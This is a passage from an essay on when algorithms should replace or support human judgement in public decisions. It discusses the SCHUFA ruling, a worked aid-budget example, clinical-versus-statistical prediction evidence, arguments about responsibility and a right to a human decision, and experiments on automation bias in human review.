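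The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

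After this ruling, a company cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having a second organisation sign the decision. But the Court did not define "strongly". A lender that rejects every applicant with a low score clearly meets that standard. The answer is less clear for a lender that reads each file, disagrees with the score in one case out of 50, and can explain why it agreed in the other 49.

The AI Act makes an exception to its high-risk class for systems that do not significantly affect a decision. The European Commission consulted until 23 June 2026 on draft guidelines about which systems count as high-risk. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the draft, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by placing a person between the output and the decision if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. The final text may differ, and Commission guidelines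 do not bind the courts.

If the Commission keeps this test, a consular officer who has formal authority but only 29 seconds for each visa file would arguably fail it, though this could be difficult to prove. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that a regulator can see whether an organisation has appointed and trained a reviewer, but this is poor evidence that the reviewer can overturn a decision.

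The Court's test and the Commission's draft would catch different failures. A bank clerk may have the time, information and authority to depart from a score but follow it out of habit. The draft's test might not apply to her bank, because she is able to overturn the score. The SCHUFA ruling could still apply, because it concerns how strongly the bank relies on the score in practice.

### One food budget at five settings

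Suppose an agency has $100 million to divide among five countries. In those countries, 10 million people are short of food, and 2 million of them are in an emergency, meaning they could soon die without help. The agency could divide the money according to how many people in each country are short of food or how many are in an emergency.

| Country | People short of food | Of these, in an emergency | Share by people short of food | Share by people in an emergency |
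|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 million | 200,000 | $40 million | $10 million |
| B | 2 million | 600,000 | $20 million | $30 million |
| C | 2 million | 400,000 | $20 million | $20 million |
| D | 1 million | 500,000 | $10 million | $25 million |
| E | 1 million | 300,000 | $10 million | $15 million |

One division gives equal weight to everyone who is short of food, and the other puts the most severe hunger first. Neither is a mistake, but the choice between them changes Country A's share by $30 million.

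**Data summary.** The software collects the two columns of population figures and shows the source and date of each. This is decision support, because the official chooses a principle and writes the budget herself. She could give Country A $40 million, $10 million or nothing, based on the figures, field reports or what other donors have promised. The main weakness is in how the data is gathered, because she can't allow for a group that no survey counted.

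The software now combines the figures into one need score for each country, based on the number of people in an emergency, and Country A comes last. The official still decides the budget herself. But if she sees only the scores, she has no reason to give Country A $40 million unless she brings one from elsewhere, because her screen doesn't show the 4 million people there who are short of food. The score supports her judgement if she can see both columns and change the weights. Otherwise, the person who set the weights has settled much of the decision, perhaps without knowing it.

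**Shortlist.** The software offers the official three complete budgets, which give Country A $5 million, $10 million or $15 million, and she has to pick one. Her choice matters to people in Country A, but all three budgets put the most severe hunger first, so she cannot choose to treat all hungry people equally. Whether the software supports her judgement depends on whether she can ask for a budget built on a different principle or write her own.

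**Recommendation.** The software presents one budget, and the agency pays when the official approves it. She is in the loop and can refuse. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) favours active human involvement of this kind where the risk is high, but concedes that the room to override may be limited. Here the limits depend on what happens after a refusal. If she has a week, can see the figures and can enter her own amounts, she can refuse Country A's $10 million because 4 million people need food. If she has ten minutes, and a refusal delays food to all five countries by six weeks, she will almost certainly approve. Her approval would then be nominal, and the software's output would have replaced her judgement.

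**Automatic payment.** Each month the software recalculates the shares from new survey data and sends the money, and the official reads a report afterwards. She could not have changed any single payment, but her agency could have written the rule differently by choosing a different column, setting a minimum for each country or requiring approval for large changes. If Country B closes its border, a formula with no border data will keep paying for food that cannot enter the country, so it fails the tracking condition. The agency could have prevented this with an instruction to halt payments whenever deliveries stop.

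Human judgement does not decrease steadily from the data summary to automatic payment. A board judges the central question when it debates severity and numbers for a month, writes its conclusion into a payment rule and answers for the results. An official who approves a recommended budget in ten minutes has not judged that question, although she is closer to the payment. However, the board's judgement will go out of date, and automatic payments can continue without anyone noticing that it has.

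### Reading the override rate

Organisations often cite the rate at which their reviewers reject the machine's output as evidence that the reviewers exercise judgement. A low rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors the machine made. Two offices could each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 20, and so report the same override rate of 2 percent. In one office, the software made 20 errors and the staff caught them all. In the other, it made 200, and the staff caught 20 and approved the remaining 180.

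A low rejection rate doesn't prove that the advice is good. Staff might accept it because they are tired, rushed or afraid of blame. The advice may also be right for reasons that won't last, as with the program that recognised wolves by the snow in the photos. Reviewers would have had no reason to reject its answers until someone showed it a husky in snow.

A low override rate does not prove that judgement is absent. Two competent doctors who examine the same patient usually agree, even though each uses their own judgement. Staff may also have used their judgement earlier, by correcting the software's weights until its recommendations matched their own views, which would leave them few reasons to override it. A high rate is not conclusive either, since an official may reject good recommendations to favour a country that her minister prefers.

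To tell the two offices apart, an inspector would need to know how often the software was wrong. Staff can check a duplicate registration against the person, but errors in the five-country budget are much harder to identify because people who agree on every figure can still disagree about how the money should be divided. An agency that sets this budget only once a year will also have an override rate of either 0 or 100 percent for that year.

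The inspector could learn more by asking the official to explain a budget she approved. If the official formed a judgement, she should be able to name an alternative she considered, explain why she rejected it, and say what change in the facts would have led her to choose it. People can invent reasons afterwards, so her account is stronger evidence if, before seeing the machine's proposal, she wrote down how she would divide the money.

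## Reasons for keeping human judgement and reasons for replacing it

An official can explain her budget well and still have chosen badly. If a formula would have fed more people, her explanation does little for the people who went hungry. Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of formulas for about a century, and the formulas have mostly done at least as well.

### Experts against formulas

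In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men who had appeared before the Illinois parole board. He chose 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether a man had held a job, and gave each man a point for every factor in his favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares this tally with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When forecasting that a man would keep to his parole, the psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, and the tally was right 86 percent of the time. When forecasting that a man would violate it, the psychiatrists were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, and the tally was right 51 percent of the time.

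The tally also gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". But about half of the men it marked as likely violators did not violate parole, so a board that relied on it would have kept many men in prison needlessly.

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, discussed a dozen more studies of this kind in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction clinical if a specialist made it informally in her head, and mechanical if it followed a fixed procedure that a computer could carry out. The mechanical predictions were seldom worse than the clinical ones and often much better.

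Later reviews produced similar results. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10 percent more accurate on average than specialists' judgement. By Recht's account of their results, mechanical prediction was more accurate by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 percent of the comparisons, about as accurate as the specialists in 48 percent, and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6 percent. In the analysis least favourable to mechanical prediction, it was clearly more accurate in 33 percent of the comparisons. A 2006 review of 48 comparisons found that 52 percent favoured statistical prediction and 10 percent favoured the specialists.

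The evidence that formulas are at least as good as human judgement is stronger than the evidence that they are better. For an agency short of money, equal performance may be enough, because a formula costs less to run than a committee.

Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition, given the rules of the contest. Both sides receive the same data, the question has a few possible answers, and the winner is whoever scores better on average. Take 100 districts with identical figures for rainfall, prices and nutrition, 30 of which will need emergency food within six months. A common way to mark such forecasts, the Brier score, takes the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the district needed food, 0 if it did not), squares it and averages the results. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives every district the same probability p will score

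0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

The score is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.3, the share of districts that needed food. A formula that counts past cases will come close to 0.3 if the future resembles the past. Now suppose an expert gives half the districts a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, with no ability to tell which will need food. Her forecasts average 0.3, which matches the true share, but she scores 0.25. The extra 0.04 comes entirely from giving different probabilities to districts she can't tell apart.

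In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree, as when two judges pass different sentences for the same offence or two managers disagree about the same job applicant. It differs from bias, which pushes judgements in one direction. Even when an organisation's staff are fair-minded, the outcome of a case can depend on who handles it. A fixed algorithm gives the same answer for identical cases, so it removes this source of error even if it is wrong in other ways.

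Experts usually object that they notice things a formula misses. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that a clinician could spot the broken leg, but replied that we should count how often her exceptions turn out to be right, and ignore them if she still does worse than the formula.

### The cost of refusing the better system

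These findings support the moral argument that an agency should not knowingly choose a method that lets more people die than another available method would. An agency makes such a choice if it refuses a forecasting system that finds more of the districts heading for famine than its staff do, with no more false alarms. For example, if 40 districts are at risk and the staff identify 30 of them but the system identifies 34, an agency that insists on human judgement will leave four more districts without early help.

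Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, it went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The residents' distrust may have been understandable, but each wasted excavation delayed the replacement of a defective pipe.

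The argument for replacement depends on the system being better where and when it is used, and a good record elsewhere cannot establish that. Recht notes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as the population changes, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. A better forecast also saves lives only if food is then delivered. Defenders of replacement can answer that experts' knowledge becomes outdated too, and that few agencies test their experts. An agency could also give the forecast to its staff and let them decide, though experiments pairing people with such systems have had mixed results.

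### Who answers for a machine's mistake

The best-known argument for keeping human judgement concerns responsibility. We ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this is fair only if they could have predicted its behaviour. Makers and operators of machines that learn cannot, in principle, predict what those machines will do, so Matthias concludes that we cannot fairly hold them responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that no one can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

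Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. His argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for unjustified killings.
2. If an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, its designers are not responsible, because they built it to choose for itself. The commander is not responsible, because he did not control the choice. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a machine.
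3. Armies therefore cannot justly use such weapons.

Critics mostly attack the second step. Schieman grants that people who deploy lethal robots are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do. A commander who uses a weapon knowing that he cannot predict its behaviour has risked other people's lives, much like a drunk driver who chose to drink. In many legal systems, the owner of a dangerous animal must pay for an attack he could not foresee.

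Sparrow accepts that we can hold the commander responsible, but only if we allow that commanders will sometimes be held entirely responsible for actions they could not control (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). That would be unfair to a careful commander whose weapon failed in a way no test had revealed, but less unfair to an army that never tested the weapon.

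Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four, which concern blame, moral accountability, public accountability and people's active sense of their duties. The division matters for international bodies because they can close one gap without closing the others. An aid agency can settle the question of blame by naming its director. But if a donor's parliament then asks why one district received no food, and neither the director nor the software supplier can reconstruct the reason, the agency still has a gap in public accountability.

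Even if the argument succeeds, it requires only that a person be responsible, which is possible without human judgement in every case. For example, a director who lets software decide the order of trucks can still answer for that choice.

### Respect for the person judged

Another argument would apply even if responsibility were clear. A person facing prison, deportation or death is owed recognition as a person by somebody who can grasp what the decision means for them. No machine can give that recognition, so letting one decide wrongs the person, whatever the outcome. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow takes the ethical case for autonomous targeting seriously, at least in specific settings, and bases his objection on respect. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi argue more broadly that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations,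 which advocates of automation overlook when they dwell on human failings.

Human decisions do not always provide this recognition. An artillery crew firing at a map reference gives none to the people under the shells, and a consular officer with 29 seconds per file gives very little to an applicant. Anyone who condemns automated decisions on these grounds should also condemn much of what armies and ministries already do. Defenders of dignity can accept this, in which case their argument also counts against nominal approval and would require ministries to employ many more officers.

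The argument is also weaker when people need something else more than recognition. A family in Burhakaba would probably prefer a food delivery chosen by software to a respectful refusal from a person.

### A right to a human decision

Lawyers have turned these concerns into a proposed right. The African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some form of it, according to *The right to human decision* (2026). In their guidelines, the right usually means that a person with final authority can review an important decision made by an algorithm.

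In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the philosopher John Tasioulas argues for a stronger right, which is primarily a right to have a human make the decision in the first place rather than to appeal to one afterwards. His essay *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) argues that in some decisions the process matters as well as the result, which is why people value trial by jury even if a panel of experts would reach better verdicts. A human judge can give reasons the defendant can understand, can answer for them, and belongs to the same community under the same law. A machine offers none of this, so a defendant may have a claim to a human judge even if the machine would be less biased and more consistent. A cancer patient, by contrast, mainly wants the correct diagnosis and may not care who or what produced it.

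Tasioulas admits that the hard part is specifying which decisions the right covers. His contrast between the court and the clinic is persuasive, but many decisions have features of both. A decision on an asylum claim is like a diagnosis because the officer must predict whether the applicant would be in danger at home, and like a sentence because the state is using its power against a person. If a machine predicted the danger better, upholding a right to a human decision could mean that some applicants are sent back and killed.

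Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tested four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machines do not reason or treat people individually, and wider effects on social power. He concluded that none supports a general right. Accuracy most clearly fails to support one, because it is a reason to use the machine wherever the machine predicts better. Huq also points out that people are involved in designing and running these systems, so the dispute is about when they take part.

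Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. A tool is calibrated if, among the people it scores as 20 percent likely to do something, about 20 percent do it. Huq's proposed right also includes due process, privacy and equality, which it needs because a calibrated tool can still be wrong about individuals. He describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the error. A check that wrongly flags one applicant in a hundred might pass any test of calibration, yet it would still have failed Taylor. She needed someone to look at her own file, and that need brings Huq's proposal closer to the right to a human decision that he rejects.

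The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets Huq as supporting better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and suggests that the public's preference for humans may fade. If it does, arguments that rely on how people feel about machine judges will weaken. Tasioulas's argument about reasons and answerability would be unaffected, because it concerns what a judge can do for a defendant.

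The right is harder to justify across borders because Tasioulas appeals to reciprocity among fellow citizens. An aid official in Rome and a Somali mother are not fellow citizens, and neither are a foreign pilot and the people below. He suggests in the interview that one need not be a liberal or a democrat to be appalled by a machine with authority to kill on the battlefield. This appeals to shared humanity instead of shared citizenship. Shared humanity applies to everyone, but it gives less guidance about what the official owes the mother.

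### Legitimacy and rule by algorithm

The remaining argument concerns the public as a whole. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part in decisions. He argues that a legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing the scope for both.

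Danaher adapts an argument from the philosopher David Estlund, who worried about rule by the knowledgeable. If we judge a government only by its results, and some group knows best how to get them, it seems to follow that this group should rule. Estlund objects that power needs a justification that the people under it can understand, and superior knowledge may not provide one. Danaher thinks the same objection applies to superior software.

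Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space, so books may sit beside kitchen goods. The arrangement is efficient, but no worker can find anything without the software. The workers know what the system is for, and in a warehouse this may be enough. Danaher thinks it is not enough for a government that uses force or collects taxes, because citizens must be able to question the factors behind a decision. This is hard when suppliers protect their methods as trade secrets, programmers cannot explain what a system has learned, or each algorithm depends on several others.

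Existing governments would struggle to meet the standard in Danaher's first premise, since few citizens could follow how human economists at a finance ministry estimate what a country can afford to borrow. Danaher can reply that a committee can at least call an economist in and question them. But then his objection is that there is nobody to question, and a public body could meet it by publishing its criteria and making somebody explain them.

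Volkov (2025) objects on different grounds in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, arguing that secrecy makes a government illegitimate because it leads officials to violate their obligations and the public's rights. An algorithm does not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so standards designed for human rulers apply less strongly to it. The natural reply is that the ministry using the algorithm still has its obligations, and it fails to meet them if it cannot give a citizen reasons because the software is opaque.

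Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, and that algorithms may catch tax evaders whom overworked officials would miss. He doesn't recommend dismantling these systems. The loss of participation is one drawback to weigh against the gains. This loss would be small for many people affected by global decisions, because they had little part in making them. When an aid agency replaces a committee with software, the committee's members lose far more influence than the families whose food they were allocating.

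### Which decisions each argument covers

Much of the disagreement disappears once the decisions are separated.

| Decision | Can anyone score the result? | How often does it recur? | Argument with most force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging possible duplicate registrations | Yes, by checking with the person | Thousands of times | Accuracy |
| Forecasting which districts will need food | Yes, within months | Every season | Accuracy |
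| Refusing a visa | Partly, since nobody sees what a refused applicant would have done | Thousands of times | Consistency, against the right to a human decision |
| Attacking a person | Often not, if nobody can reach the site | Varies | Responsibility and dignity |
| Dividing an aid budget between countries | Only after people agree on an aim | Once a year | Legitimacy |
| Accepting the terms of a peace agreement | No agreed measure | Once | Legitimacy |

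Meehl's result covers questions with a short list of answers and machine-readable data, and he considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht calls what happens within those limits "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of a score already determines the best procedure. This does not settle which score to choose. In the five-country food budget, Country A's share was $10 million or $40 million depending on whom the agency counted. Software can find the best division under either count, but it cannot determine which count is right without a further standard, which somebody would also have to choose.

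Tasioulas goes further and doubts that there is always a single best answer. Where values conflict, several options may be reasonable and none best, so some of what looks like noise in two officials' decisions may be acceptable variation. He objects that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat bail as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend, which leaves out the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on dependants. He concedes that the public also has a claim to consistency, and that no general rule settles how to balance the two.

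Huq, the leading critic of a right to a human decision, accepts a similar limit on the use of machines. He would not use them where no measurable quantity captures what matters, or where the decision calls for a moral judgement. He would therefore leave the choice between Country A's two shares to people.

None of this proves that people make such decisions well. Meehl's evidence doesn't cover these decisions, and without a way to measure success, nobody can show that a machine makes them well or that a diplomat makes them badly. In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered doctors who said that every patient was unique. If that were true, he wrote, they would have no basis for treatment either, since they too relied on earlier patients. Similarly, an official who calls a crisis unprecedented can't claim that experience has taught her what will work. She can still give other kinds of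 reasons, such as that her government made a promise or that one side would bear all the risk.

Officials may also exaggerate how much of a decision is beyond measurement. A board dividing an aid budget relies on forecasts of harvests, prices and displacement, and it can record how often its experts and its software get these right. Reviews of the prediction studies suggest that people are good at gathering information and poor at combining it. This favours having field staff report what they see, a formula produce the forecast, and the board decide which hungry people to help first.

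### An accurate machine that nobody can hold to account

The system in the earlier example identifies 34 of the 40 districts at risk, while the staff identify 30. If the supplier keeps the system's method secret, the agency could reject it on principle, but it would then identify four fewer districts at risk. Officials who adopted the system would be unable to explain why it missed the other six.

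The case for adoption is stronger here if the system only forecasts. The agency can see its errors within months and compare its forecasts with the staff's every season, and the director can answer for the comparison. People can often judge a method without understanding it, as patients do with most medicines. But a family in one of the six missed districts will want more than a success rate, so the agency also needs staff who can act on field reports when the forecast is wrong.

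Autonomous weapons are a harder case. Suppose soldiers mistakenly attack civilians in 50 of every 1,000 strikes and an autonomous weapon does so in 30. Sparrow's 2007 argument would rule out the weapon, even though using soldiers instead would mean 20 more mistaken attacks per 1,000 strikes. That would be very difficult to justify to the victims' families if the figures were reliable, but they are unlikely to be. Armies often can't establish whom they have killed, and enemies who learn how the weapon identifies targets will change their behaviour, which makes past results a poor guide to future accuracy. An army that answers to nobody for mistaken strikes also has little reason to count them honestly. Knowing whether the weapon is more accurate than soldiers therefore depends partly on accountability.

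Some decisions, such as the terms of a peace agreement, have no agreed measure of success. Nobody can show that a machine would make them more accurately than a person, so there is no demonstrated gain in accuracy to weigh against the loss of a responsible person.

### An accountable human who is biased

A consular officer might wrongly refuse 30 of every 100 qualified applicants from one region and 10 of every 100 from another. Her ministry might have a complaints procedure that applicants abroad seldom use. If a tool would wrongly refuse 12 of every 100 from each region, using it to decide on 100 qualified applicants from each would reduce wrongful refusals from 40 to 24, although refusals in the favoured region would rise from 10 to 12.

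The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can protect minorities by limiting officials' discretion. In Danaher's summary, Zarsky also suggests that members of a privileged majority may dislike algorithms because they can count on human officials to favour them. Danaher does not endorse the argument, because programmers can build human biases into software, but he accepts that careful design may reduce those biases.

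The officer's accountability gives little reason to keep her in charge, because it has never led anyone to correct her. Responsibility, reasons and the chance to be heard matter to applicants only if they work in practice. In this case, a right to a human decision would mean being judged by someone who refuses qualified people because of where they come from. Solove and Matsumi are right that a bad official does not prove that a machine is good, and the ministry might do better to retrain or replace her. But it would have to show that this works, and meanwhile 30 in 100 people are being refused a visa they qualify for.

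Whether the tool is an improvement depends on how its makers built it. If they trained it on the officer's past decisions, it will probably reproduce her pattern and apply it at every consulate. An auditor can test for this by submitting the same files with only the region changed, which is much harder with an officer who remembers the files. If the tool passes, the ministry has good grounds to prefer it for the first assessment. The ministry would still need an official who can reopen a case like Catherine Taylor's and has the time to read it.

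## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Rules on human oversight rely on reviewers to regularly catch the machine's mistakes, like the one an official caught in Catherine Taylor's case. Researchers can test whether reviewers do this, at least in tasks with a known right answer. They also have to count the times a reviewer overturns a correct output.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Review then leaves fewer errors than the machine alone only if

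e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about whether two registrations for food aid belong to the same person, and gets 5 percent of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 percent of the 50 errors, which leaves 30. She also overturns 3 percent of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28.5 errors on average. Her review therefore raises the expected number of errors from 50 to 58.5.

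The next table keeps the same illustrative reviewer and changes only the machine.

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

This reviewer reduces errors only if the machine is wrong in more than about 7 percent of cases. With a machine that is wrong in 1 percent of cases, she would add more errors than she fixed if she wrongly overturned more than about 4 in every 1,000 correct outputs.

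The formula treats all errors as equally bad, though they seldom are. At the 5 percent error rate, review would still be worthwhile if the errors the reviewer corrects were on average more than 1.4 times as harmful as those she adds. If an agency thinks cutting off a hungry family is much worse than feeding one twice, it could ask her to check only cases where the software would stop someone's rations. The formula also assumes that when she changes a wrong output, the new one is right. With more than two possible answers, she can replace one mistake with another.

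Overturning a machine's correct output gets less attention than missing its errors, but it can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

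### People, machines and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It puts different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but did worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

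When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

Experiments on two tasks used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help. When identifying birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with help. In 1,000 cases of either task, the AI alone would make 270 errors. People using its help would make 310 errors on hotel reviews and 100 on birds.

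This is a problem for organisations that promise human control. They have most reason to automate the tasks that machines do better than their staff, and reviewers are most likely to make the results worse on those tasks. However, results varied so much between experiments that the average is weak evidence about any particular office. Most of the systems tested were also older and weaker than current language models.

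Newer systems have not changed the pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI only, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures may contain errors. They are still informative because they agree with the 2024 results, and almost none of the studies overlap.

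Trials with doctors also suggest that adding a human reviewer does not clearly improve on the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their later trial on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI helped doctors whether they used it for a first or a second opinion, but doctors with AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger, so a doctor reviewing their answers would have fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

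### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Under the AI Act, reviewers should protect people from discrimination as well as from mistakes. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission ran an experiment to test whether they do. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

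The applicants were real people. Earlier that year, 528 volunteers had added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done, so they had a reason to choose carefully. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

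The professionals followed the fair and the generic AI equally often, but did not follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, little more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion (the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement) rather than automation bias. The Commission's summaries are both accurate but leave different impressions. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one.

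The professionals disregarded much of the useful advice, but the advice still changed who got the jobs and loans, and some of the AI's bias affected their decisions. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men.

The AI in this experiment was a small statistical model that showed its advice as rows of plus and minus signs, which is far less persuasive than a fluent paragraph from a language model. People may rely on AI much more in other settings. *BiasLab* (2026) describes another hiring experiment, in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. Without the AI, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates.

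### Friend or enemy

The largest test in a military setting had 9,000 participants, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked members of the public to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Each person did five practice rounds, then ten more with either seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

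In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew the least about AI switched their answer after its advice 20 percent of the time. The rate was highest, at 25 percent, among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little familiarity with AI makes people overconfident in it. However, they mainly measured switching, which is the right response when the advice is right and the first answer was wrong. Participants were also not especially trusting of machines, since they switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the source had been extensively tested.

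In a follow-up in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who may one day make such decisions. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. This is encouraging for armies that train their officers, although the experiment cannot show that training caused the difference. The cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

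The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of trials and the public in 45 percent. Used as values of f, these figures would make almost any review harmful, but they are probably too high. The paper describes the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets did 1,180 of the easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of all rounds, which suggests they received advice in roughly 519 easier rounds, including those in which the AI agreed with them. The analysis contains 516 trials, so many of the supposed rejections were probably cases in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet kept it.

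### Why reviewers miss errors

People learn to trust a system that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

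The value of d in that experiment was therefore between about 20 and 46 percent, which includes the illustrative 40 percent. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the numbers may not carry over to a hospital. But a better system would not necessarily make reviewers more alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, d falls as e falls, and the last row of the table is too optimistic.

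This kind of trust can be reasonable. An officer who has checked 500 correct outputs has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and trusting the software does no harm until a case comes up that is unlike the others. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that in his own research people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the answers later went wrong, they were less able to notice even obvious errors.

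Workload makes this worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 paper by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed automation bias to limited attention and found that people skip independent checks most often under heavy mental load. In the harder rounds of the aircraft test, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after the AI's advice. The difficulty of checking matters as well as the number of cases. A visa officer can compare a passport number in seconds, but she may need to telephone an employer abroad to verify a claim about family income. If she has time to investigate only 100 of 1,000 files, chosen at random, she will find at most about 10 percent of the errors, however skilled she is.

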